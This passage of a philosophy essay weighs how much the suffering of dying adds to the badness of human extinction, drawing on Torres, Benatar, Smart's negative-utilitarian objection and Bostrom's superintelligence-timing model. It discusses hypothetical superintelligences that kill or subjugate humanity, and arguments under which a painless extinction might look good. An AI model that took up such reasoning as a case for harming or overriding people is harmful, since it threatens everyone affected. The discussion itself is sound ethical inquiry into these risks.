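People may also misjudge these questions because their feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers. Few would feel much difference between 2,600 person-years of agony and 67 million, although the second is about 26,000 times the first.

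The psychologist Paul Slovic calls a related problem psychic numbing. In his 2007 paper *If I look at the mass I will never act*, he argues that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is "one of many". In an example from Norcross, a television report about a child whose parents cannot afford a life-saving operation raises a lot of money, but news that a natural disaster threatens thousands of children may raise less.

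In *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013) apply this to Darfur, saying that people knew the genocide was real but did not feel it. They conclude that governments need laws and institutions based on reasoned analysis because intuitive feelings are not enough. In a passage reprinted in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic likewise calls for relying on moral argument and international law.

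People have reason to distrust the thought that ten seconds of pain each would be nothing, because of numbing. They might be right that it is very little for each person, or they might be unable to feel anything in proportion to 8.2 billion people. Numbing would also affect how they feel about 8.2 billion deaths, so it does not show whether they are underrating the pain more than the deaths.

Numbing does not refute Taurek, who could say that feelings should not grow with the number of victims because nobody suffers the total. But numbing can also make people care less about each victim, and Taurek would have no reason to defend that, since his argument starts from empathy with each person. Comparing three days of dying with 40 lost years avoids much of this problem because it requires people to imagine only one victim.

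## What suffering adds to the badness of human extinction

Pain, fear and lost years harm the people who die, and would harm them just as much if a few million others survived. Extinction also leaves a world without people. Some philosophers think this is by far the worst thing about extinction, and that even terrible suffering in the last generation would therefore add little to its badness. Others don't consider the absence of people a loss at all.

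The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that dying out could bring a despair unlike that of other disasters. Torres distinguishes the process of humanity dying out (Going Extinct) from the state that follows (Being Extinct). Someone might dread a violent end to humanity without minding an empty Earth, or might dread an empty Earth even if everyone died peacefully.

Torres imagines a superintelligence that works out a new kind of physics, far beyond human understanding, and uses it to pursue its own goals. Everyone on Earth dies over a week without learning why. Torres is sceptical that anything like this will happen and uses the story only to ask what would be bad about it. Torres also considers an AI that kills everyone instantly, without warning and perhaps without suffering. Both stories end with more than eight billion deaths and human extinction, so they differ mainly in what people go through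 before they die.

### Three views of an empty world

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view. People disagree about what Being Extinct adds to it, and Torres sorts their answers into three families:

- *Equivalence views*: Being Extinct adds nothing, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it.
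- *Further-loss views*: extinction is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards, such as future happiness, science or art.
- *Pro-extinctionist views*: a world without people would be better than one with them, though getting there might be terrible.

If a disaster killed more and more people until nobody was left, all three groups could agree that it got worse with each death until the last. At that point, an equivalence theorist thinks the badness stops growing, a further-loss theorist thinks it increases sharply, and a pro-extinctionist thinks the situation improves. Derek Parfit, who took the further-loss side, thought that killing the last 1% of humanity would make a much greater difference than killing the other 99%.

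The table applies each view to Torres's two stories. The instant killing has two columns because the verdict depends on whether a painless death harms the person who dies.

| View | Instant and painless, if Epicurus is right | Instant and painless, if death deprives people of good years | Over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad for anyone | Very bad, because billions lose decades of life | Worse, because people also suffer |
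| Further loss | Bad because of the lost future | Bad because of the lost future and the victims' lost years | Slightly or much worse, depending on the size of the lost future |
| Pro-extinctionist | Nothing bad in the process, and a better world afterwards | A very bad process, then a better world | An even worse process, then the same better world |

The Epicurean view makes the most difference to equivalence theorists. If they accept it, they go from counting an instant killing as one of the worst things that could happen to counting it as not bad at all, although they can still think it wrongs the victims. Suffering would then account for all of the badness in the one-week story. A further-loss theorist who becomes an Epicurean may hardly change their verdict, because most of what they care about comes after the deaths.

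### Why the process might be all that matters

The main argument for an equivalence view is that Being Extinct harms nobody, because no one is left to be lonely or to miss the future. Torres gives the example of an AI that convinces everyone, with good arguments, that having children is wrong. People freely choose to have none, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist who finds nothing bad in those choices has no reason to regret the result. If the AI had manipulated people instead, it would be much less clear that they had chosen freely.

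Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar position through contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object and civilisation is not a person.

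Suffering is therefore central to her case against extinction. In Torres's one-week story, the victims could object to the pain, the dread and the early deaths. In the instant one, they could object only to dying early. Contractualists can accept that objection even if, as Epicureans hold, death is not bad for the person who dies, because they ask what people could reject while alive and considering the principle. A woman who wants to see her children grow up has a good reason to reject a principle that lets others kill her painlessly.

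Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question the view that people who never exist have no claim to be born. If merely possible people can be harmed by missing out on life, contractualists would have to count them, and extinction would give an enormous number of people grounds for complaint. Johann Frick, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Finneron-Burns about possible people but thinks extinction would still be wrong, apart from its effects on individuals, because humanity is valuable for its own sake.

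Extinction can still be very bad on an equivalence view. Torres holds such a view, with some qualifications, and thinks the suffering in a violent extinction would be too great for anyone to imagine. Torres suggests making large numbers easier to grasp by breaking them up, for example by writing a million deaths as ten separate losses of 100,000.

Equivalence theorists may find a slow disaster with survivors worse than a painless extinction. Suppose one attack kills all 8.2 billion people instantly, while another kills 99.9% of them over a week. The slower attack spares 8.2 million people, who live another 40 good years each on average, or 328 million years in total. But if the victims suffer from the start of the week until they die, 3.5 days on average, they suffer for about 79 million person-years in total. The slower attack is then worse if a day of that suffering is more than about four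 times as bad as a good day is good. Counting the survivors' grief would lower that threshold.

### When the future outweighs the suffering

In 2013 Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote that billions of people would probably die painfully if humans went extinct, and that this would be very bad. But they thought the worst part, by far, would be that there would be no future generations.

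Their strongest argument rests on the number of people who might otherwise live. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that if humanity survived for another ten million years, with a steady population and lifespans of 100 years, about 500 trillion more people would be born, living 50 quadrillion years in total. If those years were good, the victims' suffering in Torres's one-week story would matter as much as the lost future only if each day of it were more than 600 million times as bad as a good day is good. Some longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, expect vastly more people than Sagan did because they include digital minds running on computers across the universe.

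On these figures, the total hardly depends on whether everyone dies in a second or a week. But the calculation assumes that creating a happy person makes the world better, just as making an existing person happy does. Someone who thinks that possible people lose nothing by never being born can accept all the figures and still reject the conclusion. The future might also contain a great deal of suffering, in which case extinction would be a smaller loss, or might not be a loss.

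Extinction would also cause losses that don't depend on adding up happy lives. It would end music, friendship and jokes, and leave centuries-old scientific questions unanswered. If there is no other intelligent life, it would remove the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the dead would die a "second death", because nobody would be left to remember them. These losses are hard to quantify, and someone could be deeply saddened by the end of music and still think that eight billion people's agony was worse.

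The size of the further loss also depends on who counts as human. Finneron-Burns's later paper *‘Humanity’* points out that philosophers use the word in many ways. Nick Bostrom has used it for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to that of people today. If a superintelligence qualified, it could kill every person alive without making humanity extinct in their sense. Its future might make up for much of the value a longtermist would otherwise consider lost, and the victims' suffering and early deaths would then be a larger share of what was bad about the event.

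### Wanting humanity to end without wanting anyone killed

Pro-extinctionists often want humanity to end because of suffering, but most would condemn an attack by a superintelligence because of the suffering it would cause. Some think life itself contains more bad than good, while others point to poverty, violence and illness in today's world, or to the damage people do to other species. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children and rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short.

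The South African philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a killing-extinction, in which people die against their will, from a dying-extinction, in which they stop having children and live out their lives. He thinks only a dying-extinction is morally acceptable. He starts from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. If a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived of it.

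This reasoning supports not creating people, but it does not support killing them. People who already exist can be deprived of pleasure, and they have plans and attachments that an attack would destroy. Benatar rejects the Epicurean view that death is not bad for the person who dies, so he would condemn even an instant, painless extinction.

A dying-extinction could also involve a lot of suffering. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to produce food, run hospitals or look after them. Benatar thinks their lives might be so miserable that it would be right to keep having some children for a while, so that the population shrank in stages. Extinction without killing could therefore take generations to carry out humanely.

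### The argument for a painless end to everyone

If people should aim only to reduce suffering, as negative utilitarianism holds, an instant, painless extinction can look like the best possible outcome. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection to the theory in 1958. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty to use the weapon. Smart thought such an act would obviously be wicked.

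The argument has some force because many ordinary deaths are painful. In the American interviews with relatives described earlier, about 22% of patients were conscious and in severe pain for most of their last three days. If the same were true of everyone now alive, their natural deaths would involve up to 15 million person-years of severe pain (8.2 billion × 0.22 × 3 days). Smart's weapon would prevent all of that pain, along with any other suffering in the rest of their lives. A week-long attack would prevent those natural deaths too, but would itself cause about 79 million person-years of suffering. Considering only how people die, someone who wanted to minimise suffering would prefer the painless attack to natural deaths, and natural deaths to the week-long attack.

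One reply is that people have a right not to be killed without their consent, which the ruler would violate more than eight billion times. A strict negative utilitarian cannot accept this as a separate objection, because the theory values rights only if respecting them reduces suffering. But someone can care more about suffering than about happiness and still think that some acts are wrong even when they reduce suffering.

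Another reply is that the weapon would destroy everything good in people's lives. Most people who expect a painful death decades from now still want to live until then. Strict negative utilitarians give the good years before that death no weight of their own, which many people see as the basic mistake in their theory.

In practice, nobody could know in advance that such an attack would be painless. It might injure people without killing them, or leave survivors to grieve and starve. It would also end the work of doctors and others who reduce suffering, while wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. A superintelligence that killed everyone might create new minds that suffered too. These are strong reasons for a real negative utilitarian never to attempt such an attack. They do not refute Smart's argument, which assumes a weapon that works perfectly, but they matter for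 judging an AI whose methods nobody understands.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson replies that rival theories have similar implications. Traditional utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering, would have to approve of killing everyone if the killer could replace them with enough happier beings. If Smart's case refutes negative utilitarianism, this one seems to refute traditional utilitarianism too. The comparison is less far-fetched than it once was, since a superintelligent AI might be able to replace people with a vast number of contented digital minds.

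A traditional utilitarian may answer that the replacements might not be conscious, or might be less happy than expected. But this is another appeal to practical uncertainty, which a negative utilitarian can make just as easily. Knutsson's comparison shows that the objection applies to traditional utilitarianism as well as to views that focus on suffering. It doesn't show that killing everyone would be right, and some readers will take it as a reason to reject both theories. Knutsson thinks an empty world would be the best possible one, but he would not call it good.

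### Bostrom's model and the manner of dying

Bostrom helped found longtermism, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he sets aside the far future and asks when people now alive would benefit from building superintelligence, even if it might kill them all. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone alive will die eventually.

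In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Let *x* be the chance of that. Building superintelligence now raises average life expectancy if

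(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for safety research, for people caring less about distant years, and for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer. None of them, including those in the appendices, has a term for how people die. When a launch fails, the models count only the life people had before it. An instant death therefore has the same value as a death after a week of agony.

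It is easy to add the missing term. Let *a* be the suffering of dying in the AI catastrophe and *o* the suffering of an ordinary death, both measured by the number of good years that would be equally important. People would still die eventually after a successful launch, so *o* applies there too:

(1 − *x*) × (1,400 − *o*) − *x* × *a* > 40 − *o*

This simplifies to

*x* < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *a* − *o*)

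Only the difference in suffering between deaths caused by the AI and ordinary deaths matters. If the AI killed people painlessly and ordinary deaths involved suffering, the acceptable risk would rise slightly, for much the same reason that Smart's ruler would reduce suffering. The table shows the highest risk at which a launch would still benefit people on average.

| How much worse the AI death is than an ordinary one (*a* − *o*) | Limit if success gives 1,400 years | Limit if success gives 60 years |
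|---|---|---|
| Half a good year better | 97.2% | 33.6% |
| No difference | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Three days, each as bad as a good day is good | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| As bad as losing 40 good years | 94.4% | 20.0% |
| As bad as losing 1,400 good years | 48.6% | 1.4% |

Suffering as bad as losing 40 good years hardly changes the result when there are 1,400 years to gain, but it matters more when the gain is smaller. In one of Bostrom's versions, people discount the future by 3% a year but expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, which makes success worth about 65 years of life at today's quality. Without any progress in safety, the limit in that version is about 72%. Adding the same amount of suffering would lower it to about 45%.

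A few days of pain would change Bostrom's conclusions only if people gave that pain a very large weight. Someone who thinks that no amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering could not use his formula. They would have to compare how many people would die in agony with and without superintelligence. Many ordinary deaths are already painful, so it is not obvious which would be worse.

Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* point out a more serious omission. A failed launch might leave many people in permanent servitude or some other fate worse than death, instead of killing them. One objects that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome. If failure meant centuries of misery, the bottom row of the table would be more relevant than the top ones. Another complains that the model ignores the difference between everyone being slaughtered and most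 people dying peacefully in old age.

The model also leaves out future generations. A commenter compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The two are equally bad in the simple model because the expected number of deaths is the same. A further-loss theorist would strongly prefer the plan with survivors, since about 246 million people could have descendants and rebuild. But concern about suffering could favour the gamble, because the survivors would certainly grieve, whereas an instant extinction would leave nobody bereaved. Bostrom replies that there may be reasons to judge killing a random group differently from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes were equally good.

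Another commenter changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that fell by a tenth each year, the best time to launch moved from 8 months to 11 years away. Adding a few days of pain would have a much smaller effect.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being rather than what they want, and never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This objection applies even if the deaths would be painless. Bostrom replies to his critics that he is working out what follows from one moral view, which he does not fully endorse. He adds that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable.

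### Whether suffering is a better warning than death

The essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that political and business leaders respond more to the prospect of prolonged suffering than to death. Leaders have heard many warnings that AI, like nuclear war, could kill everyone, and have not slowed down. The essay suggests that they might slow down if they imagined their own children living in constant pain under an AI's rule. It compares this fear with the fear of hell, which led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries.

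The comparison is weak evidence. Those nobles believed they would be punished personally and that a donation could save them, while one company's restraint might not protect anyone from another company's AI. The essay includes no survey or experiment with leaders, and it accepts that such suffering is less likely than extinction. A commenter doubts that the reason warnings fail is that the death of one's whole family doesn't sound bad enough. The commenter also thinks that talk of hell would make the danger easier to dismiss as religion, and points out that fear of extinction has moved many people to act on climate change.

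People may care less about extinction as such than longtermists expect. In a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, quoted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, participants who were asked most directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. If leaders feel the same, vivid descriptions of suffering might persuade them to prevent extinction when the loss of future generations does not. But a leader who cared only about suffering would have no reason to prevent an extinction they expected to be instant and painless.
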